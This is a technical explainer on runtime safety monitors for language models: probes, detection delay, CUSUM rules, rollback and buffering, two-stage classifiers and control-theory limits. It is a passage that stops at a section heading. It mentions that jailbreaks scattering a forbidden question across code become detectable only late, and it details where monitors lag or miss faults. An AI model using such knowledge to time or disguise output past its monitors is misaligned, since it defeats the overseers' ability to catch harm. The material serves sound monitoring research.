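# Detection delay and prediction in runtime monitors of language models

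## What does a runtime monitor watch, and what counts as delay?

A runtime monitor scores a language model's behavior while the model is generating text, and can trigger a response when the output starts to go wrong. The output may turn harmful, state something false, or loop until the model hits its length limit. AI companies build such monitors for their own products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic ran for a month alongside live traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which checks whether Reflection AI's model Beam is helping with hacking.

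Monitors of this kind tend to react late. A monitor needs evidence before it can raise an alarm, much of that evidence is the faulty text itself, and the response then takes a little longer to take effect. How much harm does this delay cause, when a person may be reading the text, or a program executing it, as it comes out? Could a monitor avoid the delay by predicting the fault before the first faulty token appears?

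### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32). Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and starts over.

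The appended token then becomes input for everything after it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) write in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated". They add that a model partway into an unsafe reply tends to continue unsafely, so a fault usually grows if it isn't corrected.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from hidden states, for example whether the text is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

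pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the sigmoid function. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The monitor flags the token if the score pₜ reaches a threshold τ, and the first flagged token is the alarm.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes its hidden states, so it is practical to score every token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion. However, probes can be unreliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs worked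 poorly on long ones. They studied prompts sent to Google's model rather than its replies.

Probes used in practice are usually more complex than this formula. The probe for Beam is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, so its score at each token also depends on earlier tokens. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over neighboring tokens because one stray high score could otherwise block a good reply.

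Smoothing a monitor's scores delays detection. Suppose the monitor computes a running average that gives equal weight to each new score and the previous average, as Kramár and colleagues do for one of their probes. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 at the first faulty token and stays there, the average rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.94, so it crosses a threshold of 0.9 only at the fourth faulty token.

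Delay also depends on the unit that a monitor judges. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that detect invented entities, such as the name of a nonexistent person. The probes target entities because an entity has clear boundaries and can be scored as it appears. Checking a whole claim means waiting for the end of the sentence, and a better classifier would not remove that delay.

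### Judging, detecting and warning

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks for a monitor. In response classification, the monitor judges the finished text once. In failure detection, it judges at each token whether a failure is already under way. In early warning, it predicts whether a failure is about to begin, defined in the paper's tests as within the next 256 tokens, and this is the only task that leaves time to act before the model generates a faulty token.

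A monitor can classify finished responses almost perfectly and still detect failures too late to be useful, because classification scores don't measure speed. De Negri and colleagues studied responses that fall into repetition loops, and one of the monitors they compared was a rule that fires only when a response reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. Looping responses run to the limit and few others do, so on the open model Apertus-8B the rule had an AUROC (the probability that a random failing response scores higher than a random healthy one) of 0.999. Its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop had begun.

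The probe formula is the same for all three tasks, and the training labels determine which one the probe learns. For example, two replies may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Cunningham and colleagues had only one label per exchange, and they note that ordinary training would push the score on the shared opening toward 0.5. That score is correct as a forecast, since one of the two replies turns harmful, but wrong as a judgment of the text so far. They wanted to judge the text so far, so they weighted training toward the tokens where the probe is already most confident of harm, which lets the score stay low on harmless openings. De Negri and colleagues wanted a forecast, so they labeled every token as positive from 256 tokens before the failure onward.

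### Onset, delay, lead time and false alarms

The onset is the first token of the failure. Detection delay is the number of tokens from the onset to the first alarm, when the alarm comes after the onset. Lead time is the number of tokens by which an alarm precedes the onset. Exposure is the number of faulty tokens that reach the user or a tool (a program the model can call, such as a command line) before the response to the alarm takes effect.

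All four depend on where the onset is placed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) places it at the start of the first passage that human annotators marked as hallucinated, meaning unsupported by the source text. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first loop, even though no reader could recognize the loop until it starts to repeat. They acknowledge that a later onset would make every alarm look earlier.

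Annotators also make mistakes. In the loop study, an AI judge proposed the onsets and human reviewers checked them. On Apertus, the reviewers kept 74% of the proposed positions, and 13 of 139 were off by at least 256 tokens. A ten-token gap between two monitors means little on a single response, though it may be meaningful over several hundred responses.

Researchers disagree about how to treat an alarm that comes before the onset. De Negri and colleagues credit it as a warning. *NExT-Guard* (2026) treats it as a defect. Annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and two rival monitors tended to fire before that token, which the paper interprets as oversensitivity, perhaps to suspicious keywords. Either reading can be right, because an early alarm on a response that does fail could come from a real forecast or from a monitor that fires too easily. The only way to tell is to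 check whether the monitor also fires on responses that don't fail.

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold makes it raise alarms sooner but also produces more false ones. A detection delay can therefore be interpreted only alongside the monitor's false-alarm budget, the highest rate of alarms it is allowed on healthy output. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) makes this tradeoff explicit with a monitor that stops generation only after k harmful tokens. A larger k reduces false alarms but increases missed ones and lengthens the delay.

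The false-alarm budget also needs a unit. The responses in Itkin's data average about 120 tokens, and each token is another chance for a false flag. If flags were independent, a monitor that flagged 1% of healthy tokens would interrupt about 70% of healthy responses. Itkin calculates that interrupting only 1% of them would require a per-token rate near 1 in 10,000. These figures are rough because neighboring scores are correlated in practice. Alfano and colleagues set their budget per trace, the record of a whole session, because a single false flag can interrupt legitimate work. Their traces have a median length of about 19,000 tokens, so a budget of 5% per trace is very strict per token.

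### Four responses to an alarm

The bluntest response is to halt generation. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service sends a streaming reply to the user segment by segment and stops when its filter detects prohibited content. The user keeps whatever has already arrived.

Steering lets the model continue but changes its hidden states to alter the behavior of the text that follows. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) use a probe's weights as the direction of the change. When the estimated probability of a deviation passes a threshold, they add a multiple of those weights to the hidden state, and the multiple grows with the probability. They also observe that steering after detection often comes too late, since it can affect only later text and the faulty tokens remain in the model's context.

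Rollback deletes recent tokens and generates them again. Cheng and colleagues go back ten tokens and steer the second attempt. Zhang and colleagues train the model to emit a reset marker when its reply has turned unsafe, and the serving software then discards everything in the reply before the marker. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) argues that a full reset discards a lot of good text when the fault occurs late in a long reply, and proposes having the model output the number of tokens to go back.

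Rollback is the only one of the four responses that replaces text the model has generated. It cannot change text that has left the server. If the user has read the sentence, or a command line has executed the command, deleting the tokens changes only what the model writes next. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the discarded part before returning the reply. On a set of unsafe prompts, where resets were frequent, users waited about a second longer on average for the first useful token.

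Holding back output means delaying the release of generated tokens until the monitor has checked them. Halting or rollback can then discard flagged text before the user receives it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's Bedrock service. In synchronous mode, the service scans each chunk of text before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and can block only the chunks that come after a detection. Masking of sensitive information does not work in asynchronous mode because the user has already received the text.

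In the tests by Alfano and colleagues, each generated token is held until its own score arrives. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Holding tokens this way stops them from going out while the probe is still computing their scores, but it does not remove detection delay as defined above. If the score rises only ten tokens into the fault, the first ten faulty tokens each receive a low score and go out.

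### A worked example

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second, or one every 0.02 seconds, and the monitor cannot forecast.

| Token | Event | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Onset: first faulty token | 0 s |
| 212 | First alarm | 0.24 s |
| 214 | Response takes effect | 0.28 s |

The detection delay is 12 tokens. The response takes effect two token steps later. Control engineers count this lag as part of dead time, the interval during which a correction has no measurable effect. Tokens 200 to 213 are faulty, and all of them reach the user if the system streams each token as it appears. The exposure is 14 tokens, or 0.28 seconds. If the alarm had come at token 190 instead, the lead time would have been 10 tokens, and the same response would have taken effect at token 192, before the first faulty token.

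A delay of twelve tokens is plausible. The best detector that Itkin tested took 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets it caught, though it missed most of them. Whether 0.28 seconds matters depends on how the tokens are used. Itkin notes that when a monitor is ten tokens late, a false claim has already reached the reader. For a tool, the delay matters if the 14 tokens complete a command that the tool will execute.

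The example also assumes that the fault persists. This is true of loops, but the hallucinated passages in Itkin's data last about 11 tokens on average, so many would end before an alarm at token 212. Halting would then cut off correct text after the model had output the false statement.

A rollback has to remove every faulty token. If the fault starts at token 200 and the alarm comes at token 212, removing the last ten tokens leaves three faulty ones in the text the model resumes from, so the rollback would need to remove 13.

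Now suppose the system holds back 20 tokens, releasing each one only after the model has generated 20 more. When the response takes effect, the model has generated up to token 213 and the system has released up to token 193. All 14 faulty tokens are still on the server, along with six good ones. Deleting the faulty tokens reduces the exposure from 14 to zero, but the exposure stays at 14 if the response only steers the model, or if it halts generation and still sends the remaining buffer to the user.

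If the system holds back B tokens and deletes the faulty ones in time, the exposure here is 14 − B, or zero when B is 14 or more. When B is 20, every token of every reply arrives 0.4 seconds later, even if the reply has no fault. Holding back 20 tokens would not be enough if the detection delay were 30 tokens instead of 12, because the response would take effect at token 232, after 12 of the 32 faulty tokens had been released. An operator cannot see the onset while the model is running, and so has to choose B based on the delays measured in testing. For a fault that takes 300 tokens to recognize, holding back enough text to cover the delay would delay the first word by at least six seconds.

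## How many tokens pass between a deviation and the alarm?

An operator who holds back output needs a buffer at least as long as the detection delay. This delay has three parts. First, the monitor needs enough evidence to distinguish faulty text from healthy text. Second, most monitors smooth their scores, which can take more tokens. Third, the serving software has to compute the result and deliver it to the program that can stop the output. For a probe, gathering evidence takes by far the longest. It takes more than ten tokens in the case worked through below, while the arithmetic takes a small fraction of the time needed to generate one token. For a monitor that runs a second language model, the computation can take longer than everything else.

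### Evidence and the CUSUM rule

One suspicious token is weak evidence of a deviation, since normal text also contains many rare names and unusual phrases. Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. Data come from one distribution until some unknown moment and from another afterward, and an observer tries to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. Quality-control engineers have used the theory for decades. Itkin applied it to hallucinations, treating the onset of a hallucination as the moment of change.

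The standard method is the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. At each token t the monitor observes some features Xₜ, for example a probe's score. It compares p₁(Xₜ), the probability of those features in faulty text, with p₀(Xₜ), their probability in healthy text, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(Xₜ) / p₀(Xₜ)))

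The monitor raises the alarm when the sum Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Tokens that look faulty increase the sum and tokens that look healthy decrease it, but never below zero. Without that floor, a long healthy stretch would make the sum very negative, and the first faulty tokens would only offset it.

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of healthy tokens and 60% of faulty ones. Each flagged token then adds ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the sum, each unflagged token subtracts 0.81, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold of, say, 4.6. If the monitor flags the first two faulty tokens, misses the third and flags the next two, the sum goes 1.79, 3.58, 2.77, 4.56, 6.36, and the alarm goes off at the fifth faulty token.

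The threshold of 4.6 is ln(100), which limits how often false alarms occur. In healthy text, the likelihood ratio for a growing stretch of tokens averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Such a climb could start at any token, so false alarms come at least 100 tokens apart on average. More generally, a threshold of ln(γ) keeps false alarms at least γ tokens apart on average.

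After the onset, the sum rises by an average of D per token. D is the mean of the log ratio over faulty tokens, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a fault by about 2.7. In the example, D = 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.75 nats. The sum has to climb ln(γ) at a speed of D, so the alarm takes about 4.6 / 0.75, or six tokens. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other rule can do better when γ is large:

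delay ≥ ln(γ) / D

The minimum delay grows with the logarithm of the budget, so making the budget a hundred times stricter, from γ = 100 to γ = 10,000, only doubles the delay. Information per token, D, matters more, because halving it doubles the delay whatever the budget.

The bound holds exactly only as γ grows without limit, so at γ = 100 it is an approximation. It also assumes that text before the onset looks just like healthy text, so a monitor that found warning signs before then could beat the bound.

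### The delay on real hallucinations

Itkin ran five detectors on RAGTruth, a public collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 responses in the test set, 943 contain at least one hallucination. The detectors used 33 features per token: statistics of the text, signals from a model that judges whether one text follows from another, and the probabilities that the generating model gave its own tokens. None of these features are hidden states, so the numbers below are for a monitor that works from outside the model, though the formula also applies to a probe.

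Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats for these features, so the bound at γ = 100 is ln(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower, even though Itkin set each one's threshold to average 100 healthy tokens between false alarms.

| Detector | Mean delay on the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
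| Recurrent network, threshold on its score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Lorden's bound | 1.3 tokens | |

The fifth detector, a CUSUM that assumed each feature follows a bell curve, took about 41 tokens. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens, roughly nine times the bound. When it was retrained from five different random starts, it averaged 12.2 tokens with a standard deviation of 1.4.

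The fastest detector also caught only 24% of the onsets. Averaging delay over only the onsets a detector catches can make it look faster than it is, because the hard cases are left out. Itkin therefore computed a second average that counts each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the response, and it came to between 56 and 66 tokens. This average accounts for misses, but it partly reflects response length. An operator sizing a buffer needs to know that about 12 tokens will cover a typical catch, and that no buffer helps with the roughly three quarters of onsets the detector misses.

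Some of the misses are probably early alarms. Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, and a monitor that averages one false alarm per 100 tokens will often fire before the onset in responses of about 120 tokens. For the recurrent network with CUSUM, the share of onsets caught rose from 19% to 32% as the false-alarm budget tightened from γ = 50 to γ = 200. A stricter threshold should normally catch fewer faults, so the increase most likely came from fewer premature alarms.

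### Where the extra ten tokens come from

Itkin traced most of the gap to the detector's score. A score that falls short of the true log ratio supplies less than D per token, and the delay then depends on the rate that the score really achieves. When scores follow a bell curve, the rate is roughly

I = 2m² / σ²

where m is half the distance between the average score on faulty tokens and the average on healthy ones, and σ is the standard deviation on healthy tokens. For the recurrent network, m was 0.82 and σ was 1.25, which gives 0.86 nats. Itkin's direct measurement was 0.78. At that rate the expected delay is ln(100) / 0.78, or 5.9 tokens. One faulty token multiplies the odds of a fault by about 2.2 on average, whereas 3.5 nats would multiply them by 33.

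The same calculation works for any probe with labeled test data and shows which improvements are worth trying. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, because m and σ grow together. Itkin tried reshaping the scores to match the true frequency of hallucinations, and the rate rose by only 12%. Training the network to give steadier scores on healthy text reduced σ, but m shrank with it and the delay didn't change. Itkin also added new features that check each sentence against five fresh samples from the model. These features carried more information, but the trained network's alarm was no faster.

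Part of the problem is that D includes every statistical difference between the two kinds of text. In these data, hallucinated tokens differ from healthy ones mostly in how widely the features vary. An accumulating score can most easily use the shift in the features' averages, but that shift accounts for only 0.40 nats in the raw features. To reach a delay of 1.3 tokens, a detector would have to use the whole difference, and Itkin's attempts to do so gained little. Hidden states might separate the two kinds of text more cleanly. Itkin suggests trying them next but did not test them.

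The 3.5 nats figure is also an estimate, and it assumes the features are independent and normally distributed. A method without those assumptions gave 2.8 nats, or a lower bound of 1.6 tokens. Both estimates treat each token as independent evidence, but several features average over neighboring tokens, so the true minimum delay is probably higher than either bound.

The measured delay is still 11.5 tokens, about twice the predicted 5.9. Successive scores of the network have a correlation of 0.94, so ten tokens provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. However, the textbook correction for correlated data predicts 126 tokens, which is far too many. Itkin measures the remaining factor of about two but does not fully explain it.

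### Many faults end before the alarm

A delay of 11.5 tokens would be excellent for a repetition loop that runs for thousands of tokens, but it is long for the hallucinated passages in RAGTruth. Those last about 11 tokens on average, and most are shorter. Itkin models them with a fixed 90.7% chance that a hallucinated token is followed by another. Under that model, half of the passages end within about seven tokens, and only a third are still running 11 tokens after the onset. The alarm therefore usually arrives after the false statement is complete. Itkin's scoring still counts this as a detection because it accepts any alarm at or after the onset.

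Short passages also limit how much evidence a monitor can gather. CUSUM relies on waiting for more, but once the passage ends, each new token pushes the sum back down. According to Itkin, earlier work by Snel and colleagues found that the first token of a hallucination is much easier to recognize than the ones after it, with an AUROC near 0.8 for the first token and near 0.5 (chance level) for the rest. If most of the evidence comes at the onset, a detector that misses it gains little by waiting.

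The budget of γ = 100 is also too loose for a real product, which needs a γ of about 10,000 to interrupt only 1% of healthy responses. Recomputing the delay for that budget gives:

| Information per token | γ = 100 | γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 nats (main estimate of D) | 1.3 tokens | 2.6 tokens |
| 2.8 nats (alternative estimate of D) | 1.6 tokens | 3.3 tokens |
| 0.78 nats (rate of the best detector) | 5.9 tokens | 11.8 tokens |

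If the real delay stays at twice the prediction, as it was at γ = 100, the best detector would need about 24 tokens. The measured delay rose from 9.0 tokens at γ = 50 to 13.3 at γ = 200, and extending that trend to γ = 10,000 gives a similar figure of about 26. Both estimates are long extrapolations from one data set. If they are right, about one hallucinated passage in ten would still be running when the alarm came.

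### Smoothing the score

A longer moving average adds more delay. If the raw score jumps at the onset and stays high, an average over the last M tokens gets halfway to the new level after M/2 faulty tokens and 90% of the way after 0.9 × M. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini uses windows of ten tokens. On streaming output, a ten-token window would add five tokens of delay with a threshold at the halfway point and nine with a threshold at 90%.

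*From Judgment to Interference* measures how a monitor's accuracy changes when it waits for more harmful tokens before stopping a response. The paper's streaming content monitor, a separate language model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, labels each token as harmful or harmless as the text arrives. It stops the output after k harmful tokens, which need not be consecutive. As k increased, precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful responses that it stopped) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

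The alarm takes more than k tokens to sound because the monitor doesn't flag every word of a harmful passage. The training labels mark only nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful. They cover about a third of the words and 46% of the sentences in harmful responses, so roughly seven in ten words within a harmful sentence are labeled. A monitor that reproduced those labels perfectly would need about six tokens of harmful text to collect four flags, the setting in the main experiments, and about 14 to collect ten.

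Better training can reduce the need for smoothing. In the same study, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on finished responses but applied to partial ones, wrongly stopped 37% of the benign responses even though it waited for ten flags. The streaming monitor of the same size, trained on token labels as well, waited for four flags and wrongly stopped about 2%.

The streaming monitor reaches its accuracy after seeing, on average, only the first 18% of a response. This figure doesn't show that the alarm is early, because it measures the alarm's position from the start of the response, while detection delay is measured from the onset of harm. Harmful responses in the data average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. An alarm at word 75 is 55 words late if the harm begins at word 20, but 25 words early if it begins at word 100. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly throughout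 the responses, so many responses probably turn harmful well before the 18% mark.

Smoothing can shorten a monitor's detection delay, even though at a fixed threshold it can only delay the alarm. It makes false alarms rarer, so the operator can lower the threshold without exceeding the allowed false-alarm rate. In Itkin's tests, adding CUSUM to the boosted decision trees cut their delay from 17.9 to 13.4 tokens at the same false-alarm rate. CUSUM has an advantage over a plain moving average here because its floor at zero keeps old healthy scores from offsetting new ones.

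A recurrent probe can learn to smooth its own output. Alfano and colleagues tried averaging the output of the Iris Cyber Probe, their monitor for Beam, over one token or four, and one token (no averaging) worked better on the validation data. The probe's memory still helps. With the same limit on false alarms, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks (a chunk is one request, action or explanation in a session), compared with 83.3% for a probe without memory.

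### Computing the verdict

Once the evidence is in the hidden states, a small probe adds very little delay. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, report that their probe for Llama-3.1-8B ran in under a millisecond. By comparison, they cite latencies of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate guard models. Their probe classifies prompts, but scoring a generated token involves the same arithmetic.

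A monitor's delay in tokens is its delay in seconds multiplied by the generation speed. At 50 tokens per second, a one-millisecond probe lags by a twentieth of a token, and a guard model that takes 1,430 milliseconds lags by about 72 tokens. The same delay spans more tokens when generation is faster, so at 200 tokens per second the guard model would lag by 286 tokens.

Delivery also adds delay, depending on how the probe connects to the serving software. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, two common engines for language models. An inline probe runs within the generation step, so the model cannot start the next token until the probe has finished. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the hidden states through a queue and processes them while the model keeps generating.

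Inline probes lengthen every step. The added time per step is roughly

Σ mₑ × (t_c + t_p,e)

summed over the probes e, where mₑ is the number of hidden states that a probe reads per step, t_c is the time to copy one of them out, and t_p,e is the probe's computing time. In Khatri's benchmark, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 0.03 tokens. That test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. On a graphics processor the steps are much shorter and the copying takes a larger share of them, and Khatri reports no measurements there.

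Asynchronous probes don't slow generation, but they can fall behind the model. Khatri tested this with an artificial probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model took to generate one, and a four-entry queue. When the queue was full, one setting discarded the oldest entry and another discarded the newest. With either setting, about half of the tokens never received a score. A hidden state could wait up to 0.4 seconds before the probe reached it, which is eight or nine tokens. With the library's default queue of 32 entries, the wait could grow to 3.2 seconds, or 68 tokens. A third setting made the model wait for the probe, so every token received a score, but the median response time rose from 2.96 seconds to 5.96.

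An asynchronous probe is a reasonable choice for logging or finding abusive accounts. It works for stopping a response only if it reliably processes tokens faster than the model generates them. Otherwise, its delay grows as the response gets longer, and long responses are the ones that most need monitoring.

A model may produce another token even if the monitor raises the alarm instantly. In Hugging Face Transformers, an inline probe can end the response before the next token. vLLM plans each step before it checks for cancellations, so the model produces at least one more token, and a few more under heavy load. If vLLM runs its core in a separate process, collecting the hidden states adds at most one more step of delay. Because vLLM processes many users' requests in a batch, a slow inline probe also delays every user in that batch, including those whose responses it doesn't monitor.

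Monitors that judge text in batches add a delay that doesn't depend on computing speed. An earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system used a separate language model to evaluate the output in batches of tokens. With a batch of 20, for example, the monitor would evaluate a fault in the first token only after 19 more tokens had arrived.

### The Iris Cyber Probe in service

Alfano and colleagues tested a probe inside a large serving system, running the 501-billion-parameter model Beam on four graphics processors. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced total output by 0.6% when it had a fifth processor to itself and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model.

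A service can keep nearly all of its throughput and still make each user wait noticeably longer. The median time to complete a response rose from 3.16 seconds to 3.50 (11%) with the extra processor and to 3.72 (18%) without it. Most of the added time comes from coordinating the probe with the model and holding tokens until their scores arrive, since the probe itself needs only about 700,000 arithmetic operations per token.

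The 93.1% detection rate was measured at a strict false-alarm target of 5% per trace, which is about one false alarm per 380,000 tokens for traces of median length. Since ln(380,000) is 12.8 and ln(100) is 4.6, the probe needs nearly three times as much evidence as a monitor with γ = 100. Kimi K3, the best of three general-purpose language models tested as text monitors, detected 72.7% of the harmful chunks under the same 5% target.

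Tightening the budget from 5% to 1% of traces cut the probe's detection rate to 65.0%. Lorden's formula would predict a mild effect, because a budget five times stricter adds only 1.6 nats, or about an eighth, to the evidence required. But the formula assumes evidence keeps accumulating for as long as the monitor runs. A chunk of text ends, and a score that levels off just below the threshold never triggers an alarm. A strict budget may therefore hurt a real monitor more by causing missed faults than by delaying alarms.

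The 93.1% figure doesn't measure how quickly the probe reacts within a chunk, because a flag on any token of the chunk counts as a detection. The test set has about 2,000 tokens per labeled chunk, so a flag could come hundreds of tokens into the harm and still count. The position of the first flag in each trace gives a rough idea of the timing. Among 2,828 harmful traces, the first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of cases, inside it in 56%, and after it in 28%. The probe never fired in the remaining 6%. It therefore flagged 94% of harmful traces at some point, but only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk.

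Training labels strongly affect when a monitor fires. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one on labels for each chunk and one on a single label for the whole trace. The probes trained on trace labels were slightly better at telling harmful traces from benign ones. But at finding the harmful requests within a trace, they scored 0.60 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while the probes trained on chunk labels scored about 0.90. So a good score on whole traces is weak evidence that a monitor will fire at the right moment.

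Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. If every attack that the probe flagged is counted as blocked, the success rate falls to 0.56%. This count includes flags raised at any point up to the end of the response, so an alarm on the last token of a complete set of hacking instructions would count as a block.

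The generous rule makes little difference here, because the probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before the answer began and only 24 during it. Even if all 24 alarms had come too late, the success rate would have been 0.72%. A more serious limitation is that the attacker never faced the probe and so could not adapt to it.

The replay also shows how a monitor can avoid most of the delay without a faster algorithm. A probe that scores the user's request has often collected its evidence before the model starts to respond. This works when the request reveals the harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to piece it together. They found that these attacks often became detectable only after the model had started to respond. Hallucinations and loops are even harder to detect early, since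 the request may be ordinary.

### Two-stage monitors

A probe is fast but makes more mistakes than a good language model that reads the whole exchange, so several companies combine the two. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation, and that they worked well as the first stage of a larger monitor.

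In the later system by Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The whole system uses about a fortieth as much compute as their single large classifier. An intermediate version used a small language model instead of the first probe and passed on about 10% of the traffic. That many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage because an alarm there only sends the exchange to the second stage.

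Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts that score in between to a language model. In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

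These designs save money, but their average latency can understate how much they delay detection. Suppose the second stage takes 500 milliseconds and handles 10% of the traffic. It then adds an average of only 50 milliseconds per exchange. But if every flag needs confirmation, the system detects each harmful exchange a full 500 milliseconds later, or 25 tokens at 50 tokens per second. The system can pause generation during that time, which also delays users whose harmless exchanges were flagged, or it can let the model continue and accept 25 more tokens of exposure.

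A first stage with a loose budget fires sooner. At Itkin's measured rate of 0.78 nats per token, relaxing γ from 10,000 to 100 saves ln(100) / 0.78, or 5.9 tokens, which is 118 milliseconds at 50 tokens per second. The combined alarm is faster than a strict probe alone only if the second stage takes less than 118 milliseconds. This assumes that the second stage works with the few tokens available when the probe fires, since waiting for the end of the sentence would use up the time saved.

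Kramár and colleagues' upper threshold could avoid much of this delay. The clearest faults score above it and trigger an alarm as soon as the probe scores them, so only doubtful cases wait for the language model. Their probes read prompts, so nobody has yet shown how many faults in text still being generated would score above the threshold.

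## What does control theory say about acting on late information?

A monitor always responds to old information. In the worked example from the first section, the response took effect 14 tokens after the onset. Control engineers have studied this problem in chemical plants, paper machines and aircraft since the 1940s. They found that a delay can prolong a fault, and that a system that keeps correcting based on old measurements can cause new deviations.

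Dead time is the wait before a correction has a measurable effect. According to the textbook chapter *Predictive Control*, it can come from the time material takes to travel, delays in computers and networks, and measurements that need laboratory analysis. Long dead times are common in industry. In MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time*, the example process shows no response to a correction for 94 seconds, then completes about two thirds of its response in the next 40 seconds. MathWorks describes the ratio between these two times as representative of many chemical processes.

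### How a late correction overshoots

The simplest model of delayed correction tracks one number, the deviation x, from token to token:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

At each token, the controller subtracts a fraction k of the deviation measured d tokens ago. Engineers call k the gain. In this model, the deviation changes only through these corrections.

The table follows a deviation of 10 units that appears at token 0.

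| Token | k = 1, no delay | k = 1, delay of 2 | k = 0.2, delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | −20 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | −20 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0 | −10 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 30 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | −0.3 |

Without a delay, a gain of 1 removes the deviation in a single step. With a delay of two tokens, the same gain makes the deviation swing back and forth by growing amounts. The controller measures a deviation of 10 three times before the first correction shows up, so it subtracts 10 three times and the deviation falls to −20. The controller then overcorrects in the other direction. A gain of 0.2 removes the deviation despite the delay, but takes about eight tokens to do so.

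Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, worked out exactly which gains make this loop settle:

0 < k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

Above that ceiling the swings grow, and at the ceiling they continue forever at the same size.

| Delay d (tokens) | Gain ceiling | Length of one full swing at the ceiling (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 |
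| 10 | 0.15 | 42 |
| 14 | 0.11 | 58 |

For delays of more than a few tokens, the strongest correction that keeps the loop stable is close to 1.57 / (d + ½), where d is the delay in tokens, so doubling the delay roughly halves this limit.

A useful gain has to be well below the ceiling, because a loop with a gain just under it swings back and forth for a long time before settling. With a delay of 14 tokens, the highest gain that avoids swinging altogether is about 0.025, less than a quarter of the ceiling. At that gain, the deviation stays unchanged for 14 tokens and eventually shrinks by about 7% per token, halving every ten tokens.

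### Phase lag

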